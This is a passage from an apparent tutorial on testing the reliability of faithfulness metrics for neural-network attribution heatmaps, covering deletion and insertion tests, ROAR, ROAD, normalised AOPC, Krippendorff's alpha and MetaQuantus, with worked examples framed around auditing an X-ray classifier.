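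On the ResNet50, the insertion test gave much steadier rankings. It starts from an image made entirely of the replacement and restores the highest-ranked pixels first. Picard and colleagues traced the steadiness to a flaw in the test, its heavy dependence on how the network handles unfamiliar images. They measured how unfamiliar each image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while about 80% of the deletion score came from in-distribution ones. Insertion gives higher scores to attributions that quickly make a meaningless image recognisable, whatever the replacement was.

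Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, a remedy other researchers had proposed, did not help. The combined score's ranking of twelve attribution methods still depended on which of ten replacements was used.

### A replacement made for each model

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should erase the information in a region and keep the image close to the training data. None of the eleven replacements did both, and those that erased more information also moved the images further from the training data. Most replacements also gave the network something to classify. When the team ran the ResNet50 on images that contained only a replacement, it usually assigned them to some class with high confidence.

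An image generator could fill the gap realistically, but this may restore the removed evidence. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells wolves from huskies by whether there is snow in the background. A faithful attribution marks the snow and the test removes it, but the generator fills the gap based on the rest of the picture, so it puts the snow back. The score hardly changes, which makes the faithful attribution look wrong. They conclude that a replacement should not depend on the image.

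They propose to build a replacement image for each model. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, which leaves the final layer with almost no information for choosing a class. To make the image look more natural, the search keeps the strengths of its frequencies at the dataset average and adjusts only how they line up. In their tests, this replacement removed more information than existing ones at the same degree of strangeness.

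That result is weaker than it sounds. The measure of strangeness uses the network's internal activations, which the optimiser was designed to control, so the new replacement had a built-in advantage. Picard and colleagues did not show that using the replacement makes rankings stable or correct. Two models would also need different replacements, which makes their scores harder to compare.

### Retraining after removal

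Hooker and colleagues took the opposite approach and changed the model instead of the filling. Their test, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour, at levels from 10% to 90%.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

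The new networks have seen grey patches in training, so the patches alone should no longer confuse them. This approach requires a lot of training, however. The team produced 540 altered datasets from three image collections and trained five networks on each. Plain gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ordering of the pixels. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which each combine 15 noisy estimates, did far better than random.

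ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model rather than the model that the explanations describe, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. However, *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to generate comparison images for attributions, argues that the results show more about which features matter in the dataset than about one particular model.

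Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an experiment that illustrates the difference. They generated data with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the label, and used the worst possible ranking, with the twelve uninformative features first. When they removed features in that order without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features had been removed. But their formula adds one shared source of noise to all sixteen features, and that noise is much stronger than the signal. A linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to estimate the noise and subtract it from the other four. The original model therefore did depend on those twelve features, which is why its accuracy fell quickly when they were removed.

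Retraining could make a correct heatmap score badly in the auditor's test. Suppose her classifier relies on the metal token and the heatmap marks it. ROAR would cover the token in every X-ray and train a new classifier, which could learn to recognise the hospital from other parts of the image. Zech and colleagues found that most regions of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital. Accuracy would then barely fall, so the heatmap would get a low score even though it marked what the original classifier used.

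### Why blurred maps win

ROAR also favours attributions that form a solid block over scattered ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023, revised 2026) compares two ways of removing pixels at random from photographs of birds. Retrained networks reached 70.99% accuracy when half the pixels were removed as scattered dots, but 28.15% when the same share was removed as one solid rectangle. Scattered gaps are easy to fill in from neighbouring pixels, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird. The rectangle would therefore get a much better ROAR score as an explanation, even though neither way of removing pixels involves the model.

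Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three image collections, although some differences were small. Before any blurring, the smoothness of a method's maps accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reported an earlier sign of the same effect. Two methods with smooth maps slightly outperformed the one it proposed, but smoothing the proposed method's maps closed the gap.

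The early success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared looks less convincing because some of it may come from the shape of the regions they removed. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the weaker methods removed pixels scattered over the image.

Song and colleagues also proved that a map can improve its ROAR score by losing all its information about the model. In their example, the input has two pixels and the label is a copy of the first. If a model uses the second pixel, a truthful map leads ROAR to remove that pixel, and the label can still be read from the first. A map that always has ROAR remove the first pixel gets a perfect result for every model.

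### Filling the gaps from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues designed a test, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), that tries to hide which pixels were removed. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the pattern.

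One test on CIFAR-10 ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings had almost no correlation (−0.01 with retraining and 0.01 without). One method came last in the first ranking and top in the second. ROAD's filling raised the correlation to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without.

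The filling also made retraining almost unnecessary. Rankings of attribution methods with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least relevant were, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 when a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels. Scoring one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR. Because ROAD can skip retraining, auditors can run it on their own classifier.

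Some disagreement between the two removal orders remained, and Rong and colleagues suggest that perfect agreement may not be desirable. The two orders test different claims, much as comprehensiveness and sufficiency do. Agreement also doesn't show that a ranking is correct. Song and colleagues found that blurring the maps improved ROAD results in 78 of 81 comparisons, slightly more often than for ROAR, so hiding the mask did not remove the preference for smooth maps. ROAD can also put back snow that the test has just removed, because it fills in removed pixels by averaging their neighbours, which may also show snow.

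### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues trained the model on incomplete texts as well as complete ones, so incomplete texts were no longer new to it. For every text in a training batch, they added a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points on six datasets, but raised accuracy on incomplete texts by up to 22.9 points.

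Metric scores changed substantially. On one dataset, the comprehensiveness of the best explanations found by random search dropped from 55.78 to 31.62 percentage points. Models without this training often make extremely confident predictions on unfamiliar fragments, so it is easy to find a set of words whose removal changes the prediction sharply.

Training models with incomplete texts also changed how explanation methods ranked on sufficiency, where lower scores are better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, ordinary models gave LIME a score of 20.00 and Anchors, a method that searches for words that preserve the prediction, a better score of 11.93. On models trained with incomplete texts, LIME scored better, with 27.08 against 30.96 for Anchors. The models were versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, so the results do not show how large the effect is on current systems.

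This remedy avoids the main objection to ROAR only if the developer deploys the model trained this way. An auditor who receives a finished classifier cannot use the remedy, so Hase and colleagues recommend removing words in the least damaging way. On ordinary models, making the network ignore a word or replacing it with a mask token harmed accuracy least. Filling the gaps with words predicted by another language model was regularly more than 10 points worse, even though it produces more natural text. Once models were trained on incomplete texts, the differences between the methods they retested almost disappeared.

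### Fine-tuning a copy for the test

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, then use that copy to score every attribution method. Because the missing parts are chosen without using any explanation, the copy cannot learn to infer the class from an explanation's shape. One round of fine-tuning replaces the separate retraining that ROAR needs for each method.

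The test also limits how much it removes. If fine-tuning hid at most 10% of an image with 50 regions, the test removes at most five regions. Suppose an explanation marks 20 regions and the user asks to remove half of them. The test removes five of them at random instead of ten and records how often the copy's prediction becomes wrong. It then does the same with the unmarked regions, where removal should do little harm.

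To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random error to an explanation method, which gave them a series of methods whose correct order they knew. On images, text and time series, F-Fidelity recovered that order better than earlier metrics, which sometimes scored completely random explanations above accurate ones. This check doesn't cover explanations that are wrong without being noisy.

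The fine-tuned copy is closer to the original than ROAR's networks, which start from random weights, but it is still a different model. Fine-tuning trains it to handle missing evidence and may change what it relies on. Hase and colleagues raised this objection to an earlier test that used a separate model for scoring. The limit on removal is also a weakness, because if an explanation marks 20 regions that all carry the same information, removing five of them may change nothing.

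### Comparing scores between models

The AOPC is a poor guide to which of two classifiers has the more faithful heatmaps, because the range of possible scores depends on the model. For the earlier model 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, with all features equal to 1, the AOPC ranges from 0.35 for the worst order to 0.55 for the best. For a second model, 0.1 + 0.35a + 0.3b + 0.25c, it ranges only from 0.425 to 0.475. An attribution that wrongly puts b before a in the first model scores 0.50, which is higher than the 0.475 a perfect attribution scores for the second.

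Edin and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, correct for this by rescaling each score to the range that is possible for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible AOPC) / (highest possible AOPC − lowest possible AOPC)

The flawed attribution now scores 0.75 and the perfect one scores 1. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order, and an image with 49 regions has about 6 × 10⁶² orders. The limits therefore have to be estimated with a search that follows only the most promising orders. If every order gives the same AOPC, the formula divides zero by zero. Normalising also doesn't change the altered images, so any distortion from the replacement value remains in the result.

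### What to fix and report

Tomsett and colleagues had already found little agreement between versions of the deletion test that differ in details of this kind. As with the choice of metric, the auditor should therefore settle the following before she sees any scores, and publish it with the results:

- The model that the scores will describe. Approval concerns the classifier that the hospital will run, so a test on that classifier is the most relevant. If she uses a fine-tuned copy, she should report how closely its outputs match the original's on intact X-rays.
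- The exact replacement value, and at least one alternative. She should decide in advance what a disagreement between them would mean. If the heatmaps beat a random ordering with grey but not with ROAD's filling, for example, she might treat the result as inconclusive.
- The size of the regions, the order of removal and the largest share of the image that she will remove.
- A check on how much damage removal does by itself. She can remove random regions at each level and record the classifier's accuracy. A level at which accuracy collapses, as it did in Hooker and colleagues' test with 90% of the pixels gone, says little about any explanation.
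- Random comparators with the same shape as the heatmaps. A heatmap made of large blobs should have to beat random blobs, since beating scattered pixels may only show that blobs hide more. A blurred copy of each heatmap is a useful addition: if blurring raises the score, part of the score comes from smoothness. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the smoothness of the maps as well.
- The number of repetitions, and the spread of the results. This applies to random fillings as well as to any networks that she trains for the test.

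## Measuring how consistent a metric is

Once the auditor has settled how to remove parts of an X-ray, she can check whether the metric is consistent. She first has to decide which results should stay the same. If the score changes when she reruns the test on the same X-ray, the metric is noisy. If the ranking of explanation methods changes from one X-ray to the next, the metric may be unreliable, or different methods may suit different X-rays.

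### Three coefficients from psychological testing

Tomsett and colleagues also borrowed statistics for measuring reliability from psychological testing. In their analogy, the neural network is the person who takes the tests, each explanation method is a test, and each image is a rater who gives all the tests. The metric is the scoring rule. The analogy leads to three coefficients:

- **Inter-rater reliability** is how far the images agree on the ranking of the explanation methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures it.
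- **Inter-method reliability** is how far the methods' scores rise and fall together from image to image. It is the average Spearman correlation between pairs of methods. Spearman's correlation compares orders instead of amounts, and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.
- **Internal consistency** is how far two metrics agree about the maps of one explanation method. It is the Spearman correlation between the two metrics' scores across the images.

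Psychologists also measure test-retest reliability, or whether repeating a test gives the same result. Tomsett and colleagues left it out because their network and explanation methods always give the same output for the same image.

### Krippendorff's alpha by hand

Alpha compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement that chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

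Suppose a metric ranks methods A, B and C on four images.

| Method | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Average squared difference between images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1.333 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

1. For each method, take every pair of images and square the difference between the two ranks. The six pairs for B give 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4, which average 1.333.
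2. Average the results for the three methods. The observed disagreement is 0.778.
3. Pool all twelve ranks and ignore where they came from. Of the 66 possible pairs, 18 are equal, 32 differ by one and 16 differ by two. The average squared difference is (32 + 64)/66, so the expected disagreement is 1.455.
4. Alpha is 1 − 0.778/1.455, or about 0.47.

Identical rankings on every image give an alpha of 1, random rankings give about 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative value. Squared differences are enough here because every image has a complete ranking without ties. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) explains that for other ordered ratings, the differences also depend on how often each rating occurs. It gives the usual thresholds for alpha as 0.667 for tentative conclusions and 0.80 for strong ones, while Tomsett and colleagues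 use 0.65 as the minimum.

Alpha depends on which methods are compared, so one very bad method can make a metric look reliable. If we add a fourth method that comes last on all four images, alpha rises from 0.47 to 0.78, although the rankings of A, B and C are just as inconsistent as before.

### What the original study found

Tomsett and colleagues ran their experiments in 2019 on one small network, which classified the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10 with 86% accuracy. They scored four explanation methods on 10,000 test images, along with edge detection, which traces outlines without using the network. A sound metric should score edge detection clearly lower than a faithful explanation.

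They ran the deletion test in both orders, removing single pixels. They also tried a metric that changes one pixel at a time and correlates the drops in the model's score with the attributions. The table gives the alphas, with 100 pixels removed in the deletion tests.

| Metric | Mean colour, with edge detection | Mean colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detection | Random colours, without it |
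|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Deletion, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest alpha is still below the minimum of 0.65, and it is as high as it is partly because edge detection ranked low on most images. Its 99.9% interval is 0.46 to 0.50, so a larger sample of images would not have raised it to the minimum. Removing more pixels did increase alpha, which was 0.29 for the same test after 20 removals.

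Inter-method correlations ranged from 0.13 for the one-pixel metric to 0.67 for deletion with the most relevant pixels first. A high value is not always good, because it may reflect the image more than the explanation. For example, a metric that ignored the heatmap and returned the classifier's confidence would have an inter-method correlation of 1.

The average scores also conflicted. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input scored best if the mean colour replaced them, but SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, scored best if random colours replaced them. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, edge detection was one of the two best methods.

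Tomsett and colleagues use these results to illustrate that metrics can be unreliable, and advise users to repeat the checks on their own model and data. Larger studies support that advice. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) tested 14 methods on 256 images from each of eight collections. Alpha was mostly low, and no group of metrics was the most consistent across all the collections. Most metrics did best on small greyscale images.

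*No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar checks to a different kind of explanation, attributions that show which features make a model uncertain. Instead of alpha, it uses the average Spearman correlation between the rankings on different samples, which is almost the same number when there are many samples. On wine data, this correlation was 0.862 for one metric and 0.136 for another. On handwritten digits, it was close to zero for a metric that checks whether disturbing a feature raises its attribution. Consistency therefore depends on the dataset and the model as well as the metric, so the auditor cannot look it up.

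### One explanation or an average

Given the low alphas, average scores are an unreliable guide to how faithful the methods will be on a single future image. Tomsett and colleagues conclude this about future images in general, but it does not follow for an average over many images.

When two methods are compared on many images, alpha is close to (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. If that share is 60%, alpha is only 0.04, and predicting that the better method will win on any one image would be wrong 40% of the time. But with 1,000 images, the 95% interval around the 60% is about 57% to 63%, so there is little doubt about which method wins more often. An alpha of 0.65 would require one method to win on about 90% of images.

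The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result in test theory, shows how reliability grows with averaging:

reliability of an average over k images = k × alpha / (1 + (k − 1) × alpha)

It estimates how closely the average ranks from k images would correlate with those from k other images of the same kind. Applied to three of the alphas without edge detection, it gives the following:

| Alpha for one image | Images needed for a reliability of 0.8 | Images needed for 0.9 |
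|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 7 | 16 |
| 0.13 | 27 | 61 |
| 0.04 | 96 | 216 |

These figures describe the ranking as a whole, and it would take many more images to tell apart two methods with almost equal scores. The same pattern appears with human raters. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine people rated how faithful explanations were. A coefficient similar to alpha was 0.063 for one person's ratings and 0.376 for the average of all nine, which is almost exactly what the formula predicts but still not very reliable.

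A precise average can still be misleading. In the original study, the intervals around the average scores were so narrow that they barely show on the graphs, but they only account for the choice of images. Changing the replacement colour changed which method scored best.

An average from one setting also doesn't carry over to another. Gevaert and colleagues compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, the method it builds on, which needs less computation. By most metrics, DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet photographs, but on handwritten digits DeepLIFT did better on most images by almost every metric.

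A good average score on similar X-rays would justify the auditor in choosing one explanation method over another, but it would not show that the particular heatmap in front of her was faithful.

### Noise or real differences between images

The analogy with psychological testing is weakest where it treats images as raters. If two people give the same essay different marks, at least one of them is wrong. But each image is a different problem for the network, and the most faithful explanation method may vary between images, so a metric can rank the methods differently on two images without being wrong about either.

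Random noise cannot explain the alpha of 0.37 in the original study. The deletion test has no random step when the replacement is the mean colour, so repeating it would reproduce each image's ranking. The differences in ranking between images must therefore be stable. Noise may account for part of the fall to 0.13 with random colours, although changing the replacement also changes what the test measures.

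Some of the stable differences had a visible cause. Gradient times input and SHAP give some pixels negative attributions, and a deletion test that starts with the least relevant pixels removes those first. Both methods did worse than a random ordering in that test, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the classifier's confidence was at most 0.8. Scores also varied with the class of the image, and frogs scored better than other classes on some metrics and worse on others.

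A stable difference may mean that an explanation is more faithful on some images, or that the replaced pixels distort the score more on some than on others. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, found signs of distortion. They trained networks on partly hidden images as well as intact ones, and changed the training so that the networks' confidence better matched their accuracy. On photographs of cars, this raised one metric's alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 but lowered another's from 0.61 to 0.50. Across eight metrics and five datasets, alpha rose by an average of 0.07. Unfamiliar inputs therefore seem to cause some of the inconsistency, though the retrained networks may also be easier to explain.

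When a metric involves chance, the auditor can measure the noise by running the metric repeatedly on the same images. Gevaert and colleagues did this 100 times on 256 images for a metric that, like faithfulness correlation, removes random sets of pixels. They compared the variance within each image with the variance over all images. On large photographs, noise made up a much smaller share of the variance when the metric removed whole segments of the image instead of scattered pixels.

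The explanation method may also need to be run more than once. Schiller and colleagues reran SHAP and LIME on the same wine samples with different random seeds. With one way of estimating uncertainty, the repeated attributions had Spearman correlations of 0.005 and 0.128, but cosine similarities of 0.964 and 0.947. Reporting only the cosine similarity would have made the explanations look repeatable, because these attributions can never be negative, and lists of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when their order is unrelated.

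### When two metrics disagree

Internal consistency is the easiest of the three coefficients to misread, because a negative correlation means that the two deletion orders agree about quality. This is because a high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other. Tomsett and colleagues found correlations from 0.11 for edge detection to 0.77 for SHAP. The images on which SHAP did well in one order were therefore mostly those on which it did badly in the other.

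A likely reason is that the classifier's score falls easily on some images whichever pixels the test removes, which raises both figures. Subtracting the AOPC of random orderings on the same image should reduce this effect. The sign also matters when interpreting the one-pixel metric's correlations with least-relevant-first deletion, which were −0.09 to −0.22. Tomsett and colleagues count these as inconsistency, but a negative correlation here indicates agreement, though weak.

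Even a perfect correlation does not mean that two metrics will choose the same explanation method. Suppose they give these scores, where higher is better:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, both metrics | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Method B, first metric | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Method B, second metric | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

For each method, the two metrics put the images in the same order, so internal consistency is 1. But method A scores better than B on every image by the first metric and worse on every image by the second. This helps reconcile two findings about replacement values. Gevaert and colleagues compared versions of the deletion test with different replacements and found correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 when the most relevant pixels were replaced first. They concluded that the versions were largely redundant. Picard and colleagues found that the replacement greatly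 changed the ranking of methods. Both can be true because the correlations were calculated across images, and versions that order images similarly can still rank methods differently.

Metrics with different specifications should sometimes disagree, so a low correlation between two metrics does not show that either is noisy. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 metrics on models that read documents and found moderate to strong agreement among several of the faithfulness metrics. It calls one version of infidelity unreliable. Disagreement with the other metrics would not be enough to justify that label, because infidelity checks whether the attributed amounts are right and most of the others do not. A better reason would be that its scores changed when someone repeated the test.

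Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics and reporting where they disagree, which helps only if the auditor knows which claim each one tests.

### Consistent but uninformative scores

A metric that ranked explanation methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1 on any dataset. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) shows that real metrics can come close to this.

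One test joins four photographs into a two-by-two mosaic, two from a target class and two from other classes. A good heatmap for the target class should give positive attribution to the target photographs and negative attribution to the others. Several metrics measure how well a heatmap does this. Precision is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the target photographs. Sensitivity is the share of the attribution on those photographs that is positive.

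On 10,000 mosaics of ImageNet photographs, the alphas ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for a ResNet50 and from 0.52 to 0.67 for VGG11, an older and smaller network. The ResNet50 alphas were much higher than those in the original study, but the metrics, methods and networks all differed, so the comparison does not show that these metrics are better. The ranking of methods also depended on the network. LIME had the best average precision on the ResNet50 but only the fifth best on VGG11.

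Some mosaics combined two similar breeds of mountain dog, which the team expected the networks to confuse. On these mosaics, with the ResNet50, the alpha for precision fell to 0.24, but the alpha for sensitivity reached 0.98, the highest in the study. One of the four methods compared, B-cos, produces almost no negative attributions, so its sensitivity is high whether or not the map picks out the right dog. This probably explains why sensitivity ranked the methods consistently.

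Correlations between methods also rose on the dog images. For precision, some pairs of methods had correlations close to 1, compared with a maximum of 0.54 on mosaics of cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues suggest that some methods "fail jointly" when the network cannot separate the classes. They also note that a single-pixel explanation could earn perfect scores.

Gevaert and colleagues suggest running a pilot study on a few images to select metrics with a high alpha. In their example, they used 64 images and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. This saves computing time, because a consistent metric needs fewer images. But it could also drop a metric that tests the right claim and keep one that detects a habit. It is safer to use alpha only to choose among metrics that already test the claim the auditor cares about.

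### Choosing and reporting the right statistic

The statistic that the auditor needs depends on how she will use the scores.

| Intended use | What to calculate |
|---|---|
| Rely on the score of one heatmap | The spread of scores when she repeats the test on the same X-ray |
| Predict which method will score best on a new X-ray | Krippendorff's alpha, and the share of X-rays on which each method wins |
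| Choose one method for all X-rays | An interval for the difference between the methods' average scores |
| Find X-rays that are hard to explain | Inter-method correlation, after subtracting the score of a random ordering |
| Replace a slow metric with a faster one | The correlation between the two metrics, and the ranking of methods by each |

*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) compares 122 versions of a system that looks up documents to answer questions. Two experts checked an automatic faithfulness score on 50 of the answers. A correlation measured on 50 answers has a standard error of about 0.14, and there was less than one answer for every two versions, so the paper uses the sample only to support the scores of individual answers, not the ranking of the versions. With the same standard error, an auditor who measured a correlation of 0.3 on 50 X-rays could say only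 that the true value was probably between about 0.02 and 0.58.

The number of images needed depends on the comparison. Gomez and Mouchère used 100 to 200 images per dataset and calculated how many of them were enough to pick the same winning method as the full set with 95% probability. With ordinary training, the average was 26% of the images for one group of methods and 81% for another. The calculation assumes that the winner on the full set is the true winner, so it cannot show whether the full set was large enough.

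The number of random seeds needed also depends on how the metric will be used. Averaging ten repeats cuts the noise in one heatmap's score to about a third. In an average over many X-rays, independent noise mostly cancels out even with one run per image, but not if every image shares the same random choice. Tomsett and colleagues used the same 100 randomly chosen pixel positions in all 10,000 images for their one-pixel metric, so only a new draw could show how much the results depended on those positions.

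The auditor can calculate most intervals by bootstrapping. She draws X-rays at random from her sample, with repeats allowed, until she has as many as she started with. She recalculates the statistic and repeats this thousands of times. If some patients have several X-rays, she should draw patients instead, because images of the same person are not independent. Gomez and Mouchère used 5,000 samples, and Tomsett and colleagues used 10,000. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) also reports how often the same choice ranks near the top across the samples, which is easier to interpret than an interval around alpha.

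Bootstrapping measures only the uncertainty that comes from which X-rays were chosen, so she should report the results with other replacement values and seeds separately. For example, she might write that Grad-CAM beat random blobs on 71% of 500 X-rays from one hospital, with a 95% interval of 67% to 75%, and on 58% when she used a different replacement value.

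## Testing whether a metric separates good explanations from bad ones

A consistent metric can still be uninformative, so the auditor also needs its score to get clearly worse when the heatmap is worthless. Researchers check this by disrupting the image or the model, or by replacing the explanation with one unrelated to the model.

### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

The MetaQuantus framework of Hedström and colleagues combines the small disturbances described earlier with larger ones that should change a metric's scores. It works as follows:

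1. Use the metric to score several explanation methods on a set of images.
2. Disturb the images or the weights so slightly that the predicted class stays the same. For example, add a random amount between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel, or multiply each weight by a random number very close to 1.
3. Compute new explanations and score them. Repeat this several times with new random numbers.
4. Do the same with a disruption strong enough to change the predicted class, but keep explaining the original class.
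5. Compare the scores from before and after on four criteria, each running from 0 to 1, and average the results.

Two of the criteria compare the distributions of scores using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how much their scores changed and checks whether increases and decreases balance out. The test gives a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed. For a reliable metric, the p-value should be high after a small disturbance and low after a disruption.

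One of MetaQuantus's other two criteria is how often an explanation method keeps its rank among the methods after a small disturbance. The other is how often a method's score for the same image gets worse after a disruption.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics in 2023. For ImageNet, they used 206 photographs, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of the ResNet50) and three explanation methods. The table shows four of the metrics. Each result is the average of two tests, one that disturbs the images and one that disturbs the model's weights. Pixel-flipping is a version of the deletion test. The complexity metric measures how evenly a heatmap spreads importance over the pixels, and max-sensitivity measures how much the heatmap can change when the image changes slightly. The last two rows show the results a metric would have if its scores never changed or if it returned random numbers.

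| Metric | Scores similar after a small disturbance | Scores different after a disruption | Ranks kept after a small disturbance | Scores worse after a disruption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.698 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.610 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.562 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.480 |
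| Scores that never change | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.458 |

Faithfulness correlation did worse than a metric whose scores never change, and its four results are almost the same as random numbers would give. When three methods are ranked at random, any given method keeps its old place a third of the time. The metric chooses its sets of pixels at random, and in this experiment the replacement values were also random, so its rankings might have changed even without a disturbance.

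On three smaller-image datasets, faithfulness correlation did react to disruption, scoring 0.86 to 0.99 on the second criterion. But its scores got worse in only 50% to 63% of cases. Its rankings of the six methods were still close to random, with 18% to 20% of ranks unchanged, compared with 17% expected by chance.

The complexity metric shows that a consistent metric can still fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. Its rankings all stayed the same under small disturbances, but disrupted cases scored worse only 22.5% of the time in one test and 12.2% in the other.

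The pointing game, which checks whether the peak of a heatmap falls inside a box around the object, reacted even less. In one of the two tests on handwritten digits, it got the same four results as a metric whose scores never change. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the boxes were too large. They covered about 35% of the image, so a scattered heatmap could still have its peak inside one. The pointing game reacted more in one of the tests when the boxes covered 25%. An auditor who checked only whether the peak fell in the chest would have the same problem.

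### Why a score of 1 may be out of reach

The first criterion averages p-values, which penalizes any metric with some randomness in it. If a small disturbance has no real effect, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The highest expected overall score for such a metric is therefore (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.875.

The published results fit this explanation. Of the 20 ImageNet results on this criterion, 15 lie between 0.45 and 0.60. A result of 1 requires scores that hardly change at all, as Hedström and colleagues' own check shows. They tested an artificial metric that returned the same scores whatever the model, image or explanation, and it got a perfect 1 on both criteria for small disturbances.

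A very precise metric can score close to 0. Suppose a disturbance lowers the scores of ten X-rays by one millionth each. Because all ten changes go in the same direction, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002, although the shift is too small to matter to an auditor. Small, consistent shifts like these may explain why the complexity metric scored only 0.20 on the first criterion even though it kept every ranking. More images make the problem worse, because the test can then detect even smaller shifts.

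Reporting the size of the change would be more useful. For example, the auditor could divide the average change in score after a small disturbance by the gap between the scores of real and random heatmaps. A result of 2% would be harmless, but 80% would be a problem.

Hedström and colleagues point out that two artificial metrics failed in complementary ways. Their constant metric failed the disruption tests, and a second metric with random scores failed the tests with small disturbances. The four separate results are more informative than their average, which hides this difference.

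### Should a disruption always lower the score?

The last criterion assumes that an explanation gets worse when the model or image is disrupted, but a scrambled model can still have a faithful explanation. For example, suppose the earlier three-feature model, 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, predicts "pneumonia" when its score is above 0.5. Scrambling the weights changes the formula to 0.1 − 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.1c, so the score falls from 1.0 to 0 and the prediction changes. Occlusion gives attributions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first model and −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the second. Both explanations are exactly right, and infidelity is 0 for both when it is computed by removing one feature at a time. MetaQuantus would count this against infidelity because the infidelity score did not get worse.

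Hedström and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. Their argument for the criterion assumes the undisturbed score is close to the best the explanation method can achieve, and they do not expect metrics to reach 1 in practice. The assumption can fail badly for Max-sensitivity. In one of the ImageNet tests, its scores changed clearly after the disruption (1.000 on the second criterion) but got worse in only 2.3% of cases, meaning the heatmaps almost always became more stable.

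A metric's value can also change because of the model's score rather than the explanation. MetaQuantus keeps explaining the original class after the prediction has changed, and the model's score for that class will usually have fallen. The pixel-flipping curve then starts lower, so the area under it would change even if the heatmap stayed the same.

*Evaluate with the Inverse*, a 2025 paper, proposes changing existing metrics to compare an explanation's score with the score of its inverse, which ranks the features in the opposite order. In the original three-feature example, this comparison gives 0.20, the difference between the AOPC of the best order and that of the worst. A lower starting score affects both scores, so comparing them should remove some of its influence. The paper reports better MetaQuantus results for the metrics it tested, especially for pixel-flipping after a disruption.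 These gains still depend on the assumption that disruption makes explanations worse.

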